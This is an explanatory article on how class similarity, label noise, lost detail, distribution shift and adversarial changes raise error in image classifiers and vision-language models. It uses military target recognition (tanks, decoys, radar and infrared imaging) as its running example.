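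The formula is a special case of a result by Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*. It assumes normally distributed features and a known spread that is the same for both classes. It becomes exact only as p and n both grow in a fixed ratio, so for 100 features and 50 examples it is an approximation. A program that also has to estimate the spread does worse. With 100 examples per class and a d′ of 2, its error is 28.2%, compared with 20.7% when the spread is known. As the total number of examples falls towards the number of features, its error approaches 50%.

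Training on more examples helps, but similar classes require many more of them. When d′ is 4, the program needs about 70 examples per class to come within one percentage point of the lowest possible error. It needs about 580 per class when d′ is 2 and about 1,600 when d′ is 1.

Using fewer features can help too. If the whole difference between the classes lies in ten of the 100 features and the program uses only those, its error at a d′ of 2 drops from 24.0% to 17.0%. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* shows that noise from estimating averages over very many features can make a classifier no better than guessing, and recommends selecting the informative ones. But a small difference between the classes also makes the informative features harder to identify.

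These figures don't predict how neural networks will perform, because neural networks do more than average their examples, and many start with features learned from millions of other pictures. The same underlying problem probably still affects them, though. An estimation error too small to matter when distinguishing a tank from a bus can be larger than the difference between two types of tank.

### Few examples and wrong labels

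The n in the formula is the number of examples of each subtype, which is often small even when the broad category has many. CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of bird photographs, has 11,788 pictures but only 41 to 60 of each species (Daga and Ramu, 2026, *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*). Examples are also scarce when each label requires fieldwork. Datta, Sakib and Paul (2026), in *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification*, had 1,833 locations for 29 types of ground cover, about 63 per type, and their model was right 80% of the time. The accuracy alone is not enough to tell how much of the 20% error is excess, because the types also overlap in the measurements.

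A classifier trained on unequal numbers of examples is also biased against the rarer type. The average of a small sample lies further from its true centre, so new examples of the rarer type are often nearer to the other type's average. Suppose a program with 100 features is trained on 25 examples of a rare tank and 100 of a common one. With a d′ of 2, Wang and Jiang's general formula gives an error rate of 43% on the rare tank and 12% on the common one. With a d′ of 4, the rates are 8% and 2%. Wang and Jiang also show how to correct the threshold to even out the two rates and lower their average.

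Wrong labels increase the error further, and they are likely to be concentrated among look-alikes. Someone labelling photographs will hardly ever call a tank a bus, but may well call a T-62 a T-72. If 10% of the examples of each type carry the other type's label, the gap between the two estimated averages shrinks by a fifth. In the worked example, this raises the error from 24.0% to 26.6% at a d′ of 2, but only from 3.7% to 4.5% at a d′ of 4.

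Enough extra examples would repair the damage from random label swaps, because swaps in both directions leave the midpoint where it was. One-sided mistakes are harder to fix. If the labellers call every doubtful T-62 a T-72, the classifier learns to do the same, and more pictures from the same labellers only make it reproduce the mistake more precisely. If they also labelled the test pictures, the mistake will not show up in the score.

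Wrong labels are also hard to find, because a mislabelled picture behaves in training much like a correct but unusual one. Daga and Ramu recorded which training pictures two networks got right after each pass through the data. The pictures that a network learned and then got wrong again were partly the same from run to run, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. This record does not distinguish a mislabelled T-72, which should be removed, from a genuine T-62 at an odd angle, which is worth learning. Daga and Ramu also tried extra training on the unstable pictures. They found no significant gain in accuracy in 48 comparisons with ordinary sampling, though they could have missed differences smaller than about four percentage points.

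### Lost details and coarse cues

Many image networks accept only small pictures. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shows a tank 600 pixels long and software shrinks it to a width of 224, the tank is 34 pixels long and its six road wheels get fewer than six pixels each. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, studied a version of CLIP, an OpenAI network that scores how well a caption fits a picture. This version takes pictures 224 pixels wide and divides them into squares of 16 pixels, so the tank would span two or three squares. The resulting error is excess relative to what the original photograph allows, and cropping around the tank before shrinking could remove much of it.

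Blurring a picture also removes small details. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of blur on vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered 94.8% of multiple-choice questions about aircraft models with sharp pictures, 87.7% with moderate blur and 80.8% with strong blur. The researchers did not repeat the test with coarse questions such as "aircraft or bird?", so the results show that fine details matter but not how much less they matter for dissimilar classes.

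A network can also receive a detail and never learn to use it. Suppose it has to name 200 bird species that fall into 40 genera of five species each. Training usually penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. If the network gives all 200 species equal probability, the penalty is ln 200, or about 5.3. If it always recognises the genus but guesses among the five species, the penalty is ln 5, or about 1.6. Recognising the genus therefore brings about 70% of the possible improvement. Since training adjusts a network in whatever direction lowers the penalty fastest, the network will probably learn the coarse cues first. The cues that separate species bring only the remaining 30%, and the network may never learn them well if training stops early.

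Vague captions take away even that incentive. If the caption of every sparrow picture is "a bird on a branch", telling sparrows apart does nothing to lower the penalty. Yu and colleagues found captions like this in the data that connect the visual part of LLaVA, an openly available vision-language model, to its language part. To measure the damage, they trained a simple classifier on the features LLaVA computes, before and after the connection:

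| | Before connecting | After, with the usual captions | After, with captions naming the subtype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 79.8% | 73.2% | 75.1% |
| Dogs | 81.2% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Cars | 87.6% | 83.9% | 85.6% |

Better captions recovered most of the loss for dogs, about half for cars and less than a third for birds. So vague captions explain part of the loss, and the connection itself seems to cause the rest.

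Richer captions don't guarantee that a network learns the details they describe, either. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Onda, Bailey and Farrell, 2026) tested matching bird pictures to captions that gave both the species name and a description of its features. Putting the wrong name in the caption lowered the share of correct matches by 73 to 91 percentage points, while putting in the wrong description lowered it by 1 to 11. These results come from one network, but the likely reason is general: the name already identifies the species, so the training task gives little reward for learning the description.

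### Ten thousand categories in 2010

Large-scale evidence that similar classes cause most of the difficulty predates today's neural networks. In *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) tested four methods of the time on ImageNet, a collection of web pictures. Its categories come from WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts that researchers built to study language. The tests used 9 million pictures in 10,184 categories, with half the pictures for training and half for testing.

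The best accuracy was 34% on 200 randomly chosen categories and 6.4% on all 10,184. This fivefold drop is surprisingly small, since random guessing would have become about fifty times less accurate. According to Deng and colleagues, most of the added categories hardly matter because they look little like the correct one. A classifier is more likely to mistake a German shepherd for a husky than for a dishrag.

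Deng and colleagues checked this by comparing collections of related categories with random ones. Accuracy on 200 random categories was more than three times as high as on 134 kinds of fungus, although there were fewer wrong answers to choose from among the fungi. They also measured how closely related the categories in each collection were, by how far up the WordNet hierarchy one has to go from two categories to reach a common ancestor. Accuracy was lower on collections of more closely related categories, and the collections ranked in the same order for all four methods. The WordNet measure of difficulty avoids the circularity described earlier because it uses neither the pictures nor the classifiers' errors. It is crude, though, because WordNet places tuna the food far from tuna the fish, even though they can look much the same.

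Linear classifiers clearly beat a method that copies the labels of the most similar training pictures when there were 200 random categories, but lost to it when there were more than 7,000. Someone who tested both methods on only a few dissimilar classes would have chosen the wrong one for the harder task.

These results do not separate excess error from Bayes error. The image features used in 2010 discarded much of the information in each picture, so much of the difficulty with fungi may have come from the features rather than the photographs.

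### Vision-language models and finer questions

Vision-language models allow a more direct test, because a researcher can ask one model about the same pictures at several levels of detail. Yu and colleagues assembled about a million questions on 280,000 pictures from 13 collections. For the CUB birds, they drew the wrong options in the multiple-choice questions from closer and closer relatives. InternVL3, another openly available model, gave these results:

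| Question | Wrong options come from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a bird or an insect? | Other broad groups of animals | 99.8% |
| Is it an albatross or a gull? | Other genera of birds | 90.8% |
| Which albatross is it? | Other species in the same genus | 61.2% |

On true-or-false questions about species, where guessing gives 50%, the model scored 62.5%. Qwen2.5-VL did better on the multiple-choice questions about species, at 74.0%.

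The newest models in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini-3.5-flash, also lost accuracy as the categories became finer. Yu and colleagues report that, when asked about visible parts of the birds, Gemini-3.5-flash was right about patterns 65% of the time and bill length 86% of the time, up from 56% and 72% for the earlier Gemini-2.0-flash. It was right about shapes 47% of the time, slightly below the older model's 49%, and about tail shape only 23% of the time. A model that gets shapes wrong this often will have trouble with species that differ mainly in shape.

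Accuracy falls more steeply when the questions are open-ended. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 openly available models to name organisms in 100,000 pictures at every level from phylum to species. Average accuracy was 72.5% for the phylum, 38.2% for the family, 24.7% for the genus and 12.3% for the full scientific name.

Similarity is only part of the reason. Half of the pictures show animals with backbones, so a model could score 50% on the phylum without looking at any picture. To name the species, a model has to produce a Latin name from thousands of possibilities. When Rayeed and colleagues asked for the common name instead, accuracy was 3.9% without options and 64.5% with four options. The wrong options came at random from the same broad group, so most were probably not close look-alikes. Many of the errors on open questions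 are therefore failures to come up with a name. The bird questions of Yu and colleagues are better evidence about similarity, because they always gave the model the right name.

A few similar classes can cause most of a classifier's errors. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) tested CLIP on 102 kinds of flower, and it chose the right one 75.2% of the time. They then removed 97 of the 101 wrong answers for each picture, leaving only the four that a related network rated most similar to the picture. Accuracy rose only to 78.3%, so nearly nine tenths of the errors remained.

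Agarwal and colleagues came to a similar conclusion by sorting CLIP's errors. They blocked out parts of each picture to find which regions determined CLIP's answer, and used the language model GPT-4o to judge whether the predicted and true classes look alike. Confusions between look-alikes, such as a chimpanzee labelled as a siamang, made up 46.6% of the errors on ImageNet, while errors due to the background made up 9.1%. On a set of animal pictures designed to expose reliance on backgrounds, the shares were 60.4% and 6.7%. GPT-4o may have counted too many pairs as alike, but its judgments would have to be very wrong to reverse differences this large.

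### Differences that the answers leave out

A model can give a wrong answer because its visual part failed to capture the difference between two classes, or because the model failed to turn that difference into the right name. Yu and colleagues distinguished these causes with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled pictures using only the features that the visual part computes. The probe can only weigh features and add them up, so it succeeds only if the features already separate the classes quite cleanly.

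For 27 types of aircraft photographed from above, the probe on LLaVA's features was right 94.8% of the time, while LLaVA's own multiple-choice answers were right only 60.3% of the time. The Bayes error is at most the probe's error rate, about 5%, so at least 34 of LLaVA's 40 percentage points of error are excess. For Qwen3.0-VL, the probe was right 96.0% of the time and the model's answers 71.3%.

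The comparison shows that the features preserve the visual differences between the aircraft, but that the link from features to names is weak. It does not show that LLaVA recognises the aircraft and merely fails to say so, because the probe had labelled examples of all 27 types, whereas LLaVA had to rely on what it had learned in training about their names. Yu and colleagues suspect that these aircraft are rare in the training data, and further training on pictures from such specialised fields substantially improved the answers.

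On a collection of 100 more familiar aircraft models, some vision-language models instead scored higher than the probes on their features. Qwen2.5-VL answered 94.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while the probe on its features scored 62.1%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the features do not separate these aircraft well enough. But the probe had to choose among all 100 aircraft, while each question offered a shorter, easier list of options, so the two scores may reflect much the same ability.

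Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by giving vision-language models and the image networks inside them the same task. They tested 15 models on pictures of flowers, pets, food and everyday objects, with four hard wrong options each, and gave neither the models nor their image networks extra training. Molmo scored 68.4%, while the CLIP network that supplies its visual features scored 86.7%. The best model, Qwen2-VL, was still 4.6 points behind its own image network. These models are fairly old, and newer ones may have closed some of the gap.

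To find the cause, Ghosh and colleagues rebuilt LLaVA with different parts. A stronger language model raised accuracy on similar classes by 7.5 points and scores on general questions about pictures by about as much. A stronger image network added 4.5 points on similar classes but only 1.2 on general questions. Training the language model during the first stage as well, when LLaVA learns from captions, added 5.5 points on similar classes without lowering general scores. Accuracy on similar classes therefore depends on both detecting the difference and attaching a name to it, and general tests would have shown little of the benefit from the better image network.

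Models learn some names better than others, which also explains why a model can do well on one species and badly on another. On true-or-false questions, LLaVA was right nearly 90% of the time for some birds and about 30% for others. After further training with equal numbers of questions per species, it did well on all of them. Yu and colleagues conclude that the species it had done badly on were not inherently harder to learn.

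### How far scale helps

Larger models and larger training sets have solved many problems in machine vision, and someone could reasonably expect them to solve this one. On several well-known tests of fine-grained classification, which means telling apart subtypes of one broad category, little error is left. Yu and colleagues list the best results of specialised models:

| Test | Classes | Accuracy |
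|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (dishes) | 101 | 98.6% |
| Stanford Dogs | 120 | 97.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 97.1% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 100 | 95.4% |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 200 | 93.1% |

At this level, wrong labels in the test pictures could account for a noticeable part of the remaining error. These results also rule out a high Bayes error for such pictures, even if the dog breeds or car models look alike to most people.

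However, the tests used a fixed list of classes, roughly 60 to 1,000 pictures of each, and models built for the purpose. Accuracy is much lower without these conditions. In the study by Rayeed and colleagues, the best general-purpose model gave the right scientific name for 26.9% of the pictures. BioCLIP-2, a specialised model, reached 54.4%, even though its training data included the collection the pictures came from.

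Recognising individual animals is harder still. Rayeed and colleagues showed the 18 models pairs of pictures and asked whether both showed the same animal. On randomly chosen pairs, the average d′ was about 0.4 and accuracy was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then used a separate network to select pairs of different animals that looked as alike as possible and pairs of the same animal that looked as different as possible. On these pairs, d′ was negative for 17 of the 18 models, meaning that they answered "same" more often when the animals were different than when they were the same. A specialised model did just as badly. The models evidently relied on overall resemblance, such as similar pose and lighting, instead of the markings that identify an animal.

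Rayeed and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's size helps mainly with coarse categories, but the evidence for this is weak. When InternVL3 grew from 8 billion to 38 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), its accuracy rose by 18.7 points for the biological class and by 6.5 points for the scientific name. In relative terms, however, the scientific name improved more. Its score rose by about half, from 12.4% to 18.9%, while the score for the class rose by just over a third. Another model family, Qwen3-VL, got worse at the class and better at the scientific name as it grew. Still, the larger InternVL3 got more than four fifths of the scientific names wrong.

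Yu and colleagues found that making image networks larger also improved accuracy only slightly. Enlarging DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without captions, raised its average accuracy on similar classes by 0.6 points, and enlarging it again added 0.3 points. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million selected pictures and did at least as well as EVA-CLIP, which was trained on over 2 billion pictures from the web.

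The worked model may explain why adding more data can help less than expected. Its n is the number of correctly labelled examples of the two classes in question, so a billion pictures of other things do not raise it, although they may supply better features. Extra examples of the right kind do help, but adding them carelessly can worsen performance on other tasks. When Yu and colleagues gave a version of InternVL a final round of training on fine-grained questions alone, its score on AI2D, a test about diagrams, fell from 65.3% to 48.7%. Mixing those questions with general ones in equal parts kept the AI2D score at 65.0%, and the model named 83.8% of the CUB birds correctly without any options to choose from.

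## Difficulty, changed conditions and deception

In most of the tests described so far, the training and test pictures came from the same collection. In use, a classifier may encounter weather, cameras or surroundings not represented in its training pictures. This difference between training and use is called distribution shift. An adversary, someone who wants the classifier to fail, may also alter the object or the picture.

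A classifier may label a T-72 as a T-62 because the two tanks look alike from the camera's angle, because the picture shows snow when every training picture showed sand, or because the crew has hung panels over the wheels. The remedy depends on the cause. A sharper camera may help with look-alikes, training pictures with snow may help in winter, and a different kind of sensor may be needed against the panels.

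### Telling the causes apart

*HSFM* (2026) describes *MetaShift*, a test in which two causes of error are easily confused. The training pictures show 611 cats on sofas and beds and 512 dogs on benches and bikes, while the test pictures show 201 cats and 259 dogs with shelves in the background. A network can do well in training by learning that sofas go with cats. The sofa is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the class in the training data but is not part of the object, and it is useless when every picture has a shelf. But cats and dogs also look alike, so a wrong answer could come from the new background or from the similarity between the animals.

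To find the cause of an error, a researcher could train a second network on pictures with shelves and test it on other pictures with shelves. If the error disappears, the shift caused it. If it remains, the likely cause is the similarity of cats and dogs, or a flaw in training such as too few examples.

Deception has to be tested differently because an adversary chooses the most harmful change, which usually does much more harm than a random change of the same size.

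| Suspected cause | Check | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Similar classes | Train and test under the same conditions | Errors remain, mostly between the same few classes |
| Distribution shift | Add training examples from the new conditions | Errors fall |
| An adversary | Compare the alteration with random ones of the same size | Random alterations cause far fewer errors |

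These checks can give mixed results, because a change of conditions can also make classes more similar, as fog does when it hides the tanks' road wheels. A network that trains and works in fog will probably still make more errors than one that trains and works in sunshine. (Heavy rain and fog can also degrade a network's estimates of its own confidence, as *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) found.)

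### A small drift

Suppose that in the drone example, where d′ is 2, crews remove a fitting from the back of every type B vehicle, shortening it by 25 centimetres, or half a standard deviation. If the software keeps its old threshold of 6.5 metres, the average type B vehicle is now half a standard deviation above it instead of one, and the error rate on type B rises from 15.9% to 30.9%.

In general, if one class drifts δ standard deviations towards the other, its error rate becomes

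Φ(−(d′/2 − δ))

For a drift of half a standard deviation, this gives:

| d′ before the drift | Error on the class before | Error after | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| 1 | 30.9% | 50% | 19.1 |

The same drift adds more than four times as many misidentified vehicles when two classes are similar (a d′ of 1) as when they are distinct (a d′ of 4), because more of a similar class lies just on the correct side of the threshold. The proportional increase is larger for the distinct pair, whose errors almost triple, while the similar pair's errors rise by about 60%.

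New training examples would hardly help here. The type B vehicles really are closer in length to type A, so d′ has fallen from 2 to 1.5. With the old threshold, the average error over both types is 23.4%, and the lowest possible error for two equally common types is 22.7%.

Suppose instead that a faulty altimeter makes every vehicle of both types measure 25 centimetres short. The error on type B again rises to 30.9%, but the error on type A falls to 6.7%, so the average is 18.8%. The separation between the types is still 2, and lowering the threshold by 25 centimetres brings the average back to 15.9%. Both changes are distribution shifts, but retraining restores the original accuracy only when the classes are still as far apart as before.

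### Do disturbances hurt similar classes more?

The calculation assumes normal curves and a drift in the worst direction, so it needs checking against real classifiers. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with a ten-class task and added five or ten classes that were either close in meaning to the original ones or far from them. They made small changes to computer-generated pictures and counted how often a classifier changed its answer. Answers were generally more stable when the added classes were dissimilar to the originals.

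This is fairly direct evidence, because Zhang and colleagues kept the type of network and the training method the same. But they counted changed answers instead of wrong ones, and they warn that real photographs may give different results from generated ones. Closeness in meaning is also only a rough guide to how alike two classes look.

The blur tests by Yu and colleagues gave less consistent results. On the CUB bird species, strong blur lowered the accuracy of a linear probe on Qwen2.5-VL's features from 85.6% to 70.5%. InternVL3's features separate the species less well even without blur, and accuracy with them fell about twice as much, from 69.4% to 40.0%, which fits the calculation. On aircraft models, however, the probe on Qwen2.5-VL's features started at only 62.1% and fell to 55.1%, a smaller loss than on the birds.

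So predicting how much a disturbance will reduce accuracy requires knowing which details it destroys, as well as how accurate the classifier is on clear pictures. Blur removes fine plumage patterns but may leave the outline of an aircraft visible. *Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) found that noise and lower resolution can change which collections have the finest distinctions between classes, as measured from a network's features. As pictures got worse, a collection of North American birds became more fine-grained than collections of aircraft, cars and food.

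A study of people offers possible counter-evidence. In *Object categorization in finer levels requires higher spatial frequencies* (2017), volunteers sorted noisy pictures into broad, intermediate and fine categories. More noise lowered their accuracy, but the size of the drop did not differ significantly between levels. This is only weak evidence that noise affects all levels equally. The study also found that finer categories depend more on fine detail, which blur removes first, whereas noise damages coarse and fine detail together.

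### Vehicles at night

A condition that is common in a dataset should not be mistaken for a shift, even when it accounts for many of the errors. In *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition*, Lima, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) assembled 24,945 Brazilian police surveillance pictures of 16,297 vehicles and trained networks to identify each vehicle's make, model and type. Infrared pictures, nearly all taken at night, made up 21.5% of the collection but accounted for between 39% and 53% of the best network's errors.

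Combining these shares with the network's overall accuracy gives the error rates for each kind of picture:

| Task | Share of errors from infrared pictures | Error rate on infrared pictures | Error rate on other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make | 53.4% | 13.9% | 3.3% |
| Model | 42.9% | 18.2% | 6.6% |
| Type | 39.4% | 7.1% | 3.0% |

The network's errors on infrared night pictures seem to come from lost detail, because infrared pictures have less contrast in fine details and headlights can overexpose them. A lack of night pictures in training is a less likely cause. Lima and colleagues treated infrared as one of the colour classes and kept the mix of colours nearly the same when they divided the collection into training and test sets, so about a fifth of the training pictures were infrared too.

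The error rate for make rises the most, by a factor of about four. Lima and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture each network relied on. The network that identifies make relied mainly on the manufacturer's badge, while the network that identifies model used other parts, such as the headlights. A badge is small, so glare or low contrast can probably hide it more easily.

Some vehicles are hard to tell apart even in daylight. The Peugeot Boxer and the Fiat Ducato are vans with almost the same body, and the best network confused them in pictures taken from behind. If the badge is the main difference between two vans, they look nearly identical when it is hidden. Similarity and poor light together cause more errors than either would alone.

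Part of the extra error at night may still be avoidable. Non-infrared pictures outnumbered infrared ones by almost four to one, so training may have favoured details visible by day. Retraining with more infrared pictures would show how much of the gap comes from the small number of examples and how much from the detail that infrared pictures lack.

The collection also shows that scores on easier pictures can be misleading. Lima and colleagues trained only the last layer of a network called ViT-b16, which then identified the right car model in 94.6% of pictures in CompCars, an older surveillance collection with 281 models, all seen from the front. The same method reached only 57.4% on the new collection, even though that collection has just 136 models. The researchers trained the network separately for each collection, so a distribution shift does not explain the drop either. Training every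 layer of a different network brought accuracy on the new collection to 90.9%, so most of the errors were avoidable.

### Objects in unrelated places

Clearer evidence of shift comes from ImageNet-OOC1k, a test that Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) present in *How Far Is Too Far?* They made about 954,000 pictures by cutting objects from 918 classes out of photographs and pasting them into 260 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. For each picture, they measured the distance between the class of the new object and that of the object it replaced. The distance is short when a bird replaces another bird and long when it replaces a television.

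Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models, and accuracy fell in all of them as this distance grew. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related ones, with an average drop of 14.5 points.

This result is compatible with the effect of similar classes, because the greater distance that leads to more errors here is between an object and its background. Bersch and colleagues changed how well the surroundings fit the object, but not how similar the classes were. The classifier chooses from the same thousand classes for every picture, and a hen looks as much like a partridge in a living room as it does in a farmyard.

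The surroundings matter because networks use them as a feature. When the object was removed and nothing was put in its place, six representative models still named its class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the right one. The background therefore directs the network to a group of classes, which is roughly the right group if the background is related to the object. If two classes are very similar, the object gives little evidence for one over the other, so a misleading background could probably change the answer more easily, though the experiment did not test this.

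Accuracy declined with distance on average, but it tended to rise for 76 of the 260 backgrounds, more often with human surroundings, such as rooms and streets, than with natural scenes. Pasting objects onto backgrounds can also leave visible traces. After Bersch and colleagues allowed for the position and size of the objects and for the difficulty of each background and cut-out, the average decline was 9.9 points, so these factors explain only part of the decline.

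The distance measure matters more. It is based on the numbers that trained classifiers use to tell classes apart. Distances based on the meaning of class names, or on the WordNet hierarchy, did not produce a steady decline. The result therefore concerns what networks treat as related, which may differ from what people would call an unusual setting.

Some of the errors were avoidable even when the background was unrelated to the object. In one network, the final answer sometimes matched the background even though many small regions of the picture indicated the right object. A rule for detecting such cases corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. Bersch and colleagues tuned the rule on the same pictures, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

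### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of feature values where its answer changes. With one feature, the boundary is a threshold. To cause a wrong answer, an adversary must move an object's features across the boundary, so objects closer to it need less alteration. Members of similar classes are closer to the boundary on average, so smaller changes are enough to get them misclassified.

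Suppose an adversary can change every vehicle's measured length by up to half a standard deviation and always moves it the full amount towards the boundary. Both types then have the error rates shown in the drift table, which are 6.7% at a d′ of 4, 30.9% at a d′ of 2 and 50% at a d′ of 1. If each measurement instead moved half a standard deviation in a random direction, the average error rate at a d′ of 2 would be 18.8%.

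The gap between the effects of chosen and random changes grows with the number of features. With 100 independent features, a random change half a standard deviation long moves an object only about a twentieth of a standard deviation along the direction that separates the classes. At a d′ of 2, the error rate stays at about 15.9%. An adversary who knows that direction can make the whole change along it and raise the error rate to 30.9%. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, which is one reason an alteration too small for people to notice can change a network's classification.

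### Cats and dogs after adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered pictures with their correct labels. Researchers measure robust accuracy, the share of right answers when an adversary may alter each picture within a fixed limit. Most of this work uses CIFAR-10, which has four classes of vehicle and six of animal.

Adversarial training helps some classes much more than others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), an ordinary network got all the altered pictures wrong. After adversarial training, the error rate on altered pictures was 56.4% on average but 82.4% for cats. The error rate on unaltered cats was 32.8%, about twice the average. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025), accuracy on altered pictures was 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats.

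Differences in the number of examples cannot explain this, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in every class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) pointed this out and found that adversarial training widens the gaps between classes.

The weakest classes also vary little from one network to another. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, calculated, for 17 adversarially trained networks, a distance that an alteration must exceed to change a correct answer. The average guaranteed distance was shortest for cats in 13 of the networks and for dogs in the other four. In the network with the highest robust accuracy, it was 0.28 for cats and 0.62 for cars. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because cats and dogs look alike. Their comparison alone cannot establish that, since cat pictures might be difficult for another reason, such as more varied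 poses.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *DAFA*. They trained one network on pictures of cats and four other kinds of animal, and another on the same cat pictures and four classes of non-animal. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. The cats' poses and the quality of the pictures cannot explain this reversal, since both were the same for the two networks.

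Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they paired birds with one other class at a time. Robust accuracy on birds was lowest against deer, higher against horses and highest against trucks. In the network's features, deer were also the closest to birds, followed by horses and then trucks. Across the ten classes of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy correlated with a class's average distance from the others but not with how varied its pictures were. Earlier work had emphasised variety, and ten classes are too few to rule out an effect.

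They also proved a version of the result for two normally distributed classes with different spreads. The error on the more spread-out class falls as the classes move apart, and so does the gap between the two error rates. In their formula, an adversary's limit reduces the distance between each class and the middle, just as the drift did above.

This suggests shifting the balance between each hard class and its look-alikes. Lee and colleagues did so, making the network more likely to label a picture "cat" when it might otherwise have labelled it "dog". Earlier methods mostly held back the easy classes to give the hard ones more weight. With the new method, robust accuracy on the worst class rose from 21.3% to 30.5%, while the average fell by less than one point. The adjustment resembles moving a threshold between two overlapping classes, since some of the gain for cats is offset by lower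 accuracy on similar animals. The network still misclassified more than two thirds of the altered pictures in its worst class.

### Decoys and camouflage

An adversary in the field usually changes the object instead of the image file. Camouflage makes a target look more like its surroundings or something harmless, while a decoy makes something harmless look like a target. In both cases, the adversary deliberately makes two classes look more alike.

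Camouflage works by hiding features or by making them resemble those of another class. In the earlier example, length and engine heat together gave a d′ of 2.5 and a lowest possible error of 10.6%. If the crew of a hostile vehicle hides the engine's heat so well that it no longer helps separate the types, only length remains and the lowest possible error rises to 15.9%. However, if hiding the heat produces an unusual heat reading, a classifier that has seen examples of such readings may learn to treat them as a sign of camouflage.

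Decoys mainly make a classifier's alarms less reliable, especially if the classifier was working well. In the earlier example with 50 hostile vehicles among 1,000, a classifier with a d′ of 4 raised about 49 correct alarms and 22 false ones. Adding 50 decoys whose measurements match those of hostile vehicles causes about 49 more false alarms and lowers the share of alarms that are correct from 69% to 41%. With a d′ of 2, that share falls only from 22% to 18%, because most alarms were already false.

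A good decoy differs from an alteration that people cannot see. In 1944, a US Army unit used inflatable tanks to mislead German observers about where forces were. If such a decoy matches a real tank in every feature that people and machines can observe, both will mistake it for one. A person can still correctly identify what is in a picture with an invisible alteration, so the picture still contains the information that the network needs.

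A sensor can expose a decoy by measuring something the decoy's maker did not copy. If an inflatable tank has the right shape but no engine, its d′ from a real tank is zero in a photograph but may be 1.5 in engine heat. With equal numbers of tanks and decoys, measuring heat would then lower the minimum possible error from 50% to 22.7%. Training pictures of decoys help for the same reason, if the decoys differ visibly from real tanks. But an opponent who learns of the heat sensor can put a heater in the next decoy, and the 22.7% figure would no longer hold.

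## Similar targets in military image recognition

Radar and the heat sensors that expose inflatable tanks are two common alternatives to ordinary cameras in automatic target recognition (ATR). Both work at night, and radar also works through cloud, but their images can hide familiar differences between vehicles, such as the number of road wheels.

### Radar and infrared pictures

Most radar research on automatic target recognition (ATR) uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft or satellite sends out radio pulses as it moves, and a computer combines the echoes from many positions into an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. The brightness of each spot in the image shows how strongly that part of the scene reflects the pulse back to the radar. Flat plates that face the radar and corners where plates meet appear as bright points, while smooth surfaces that reflect the pulse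 elsewhere stay dark. A vehicle also casts a shadow in the image because it blocks the pulse from reaching the ground behind it.

The pattern of bright points depends on the azimuth, which is the horizontal direction from which the radar views the vehicle, and the depression angle, which is how steeply the beam points down. According to Zhou and colleagues, even a small change in either angle may alter the strongest points, so pictures of one class vary more and different classes become harder to separate. In terms of d′, the spread grows and the distance between the averages may shrink. Radar pictures also contain speckle, a grainy pattern that arises where echoes reinforce or cancel one another.

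The radar that produced the MSTAR images has a resolution of about 30 centimetres, which makes a 7-metre tank hull only about 23 resolution cells long. Counting road wheels from above is hardly possible at this resolution, so a classifier has to rely on the overall pattern of bright points and shadow.

An infrared camera records the heat that objects give off. Classical infrared software looks for patches warmer than their surroundings, cuts them out, and compares their shape and hot spots with stored examples. Newer systems use a neural network for some or all of these steps. When a tank has just been driving, its engine, exhaust and tracks stand out. The same tank looks different after a night with its engine off, or when the sun has warmed one side. Around dawn and dusk, a parked vehicle can be almost as warm as the ground and nearly disappear from the picture.

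### The Johnson criteria

In 1958 John Johnson, a US Army researcher, measured how much detail people need for different tasks. Observers looked at scale models of vehicles and other targets through night-vision equipment. Johnson found the conditions under which they could just manage each task, then checked how fine a pattern of black and white bars they could make out under the same conditions. He expressed the result as the number of line pairs, each one black bar and one white bar, that would fit across the target's smallest dimension. A digital picture needs at least two pixels per line pair:

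| Task | Line pairs | Pixels, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that something is there | 1.0 | 2 |
| Tell which way it is facing | 1.4 | 3 |
| Recognise its type, such as tank or truck | 4.0 | 8 |
| Identify the exact model | 6.4 | 13 |

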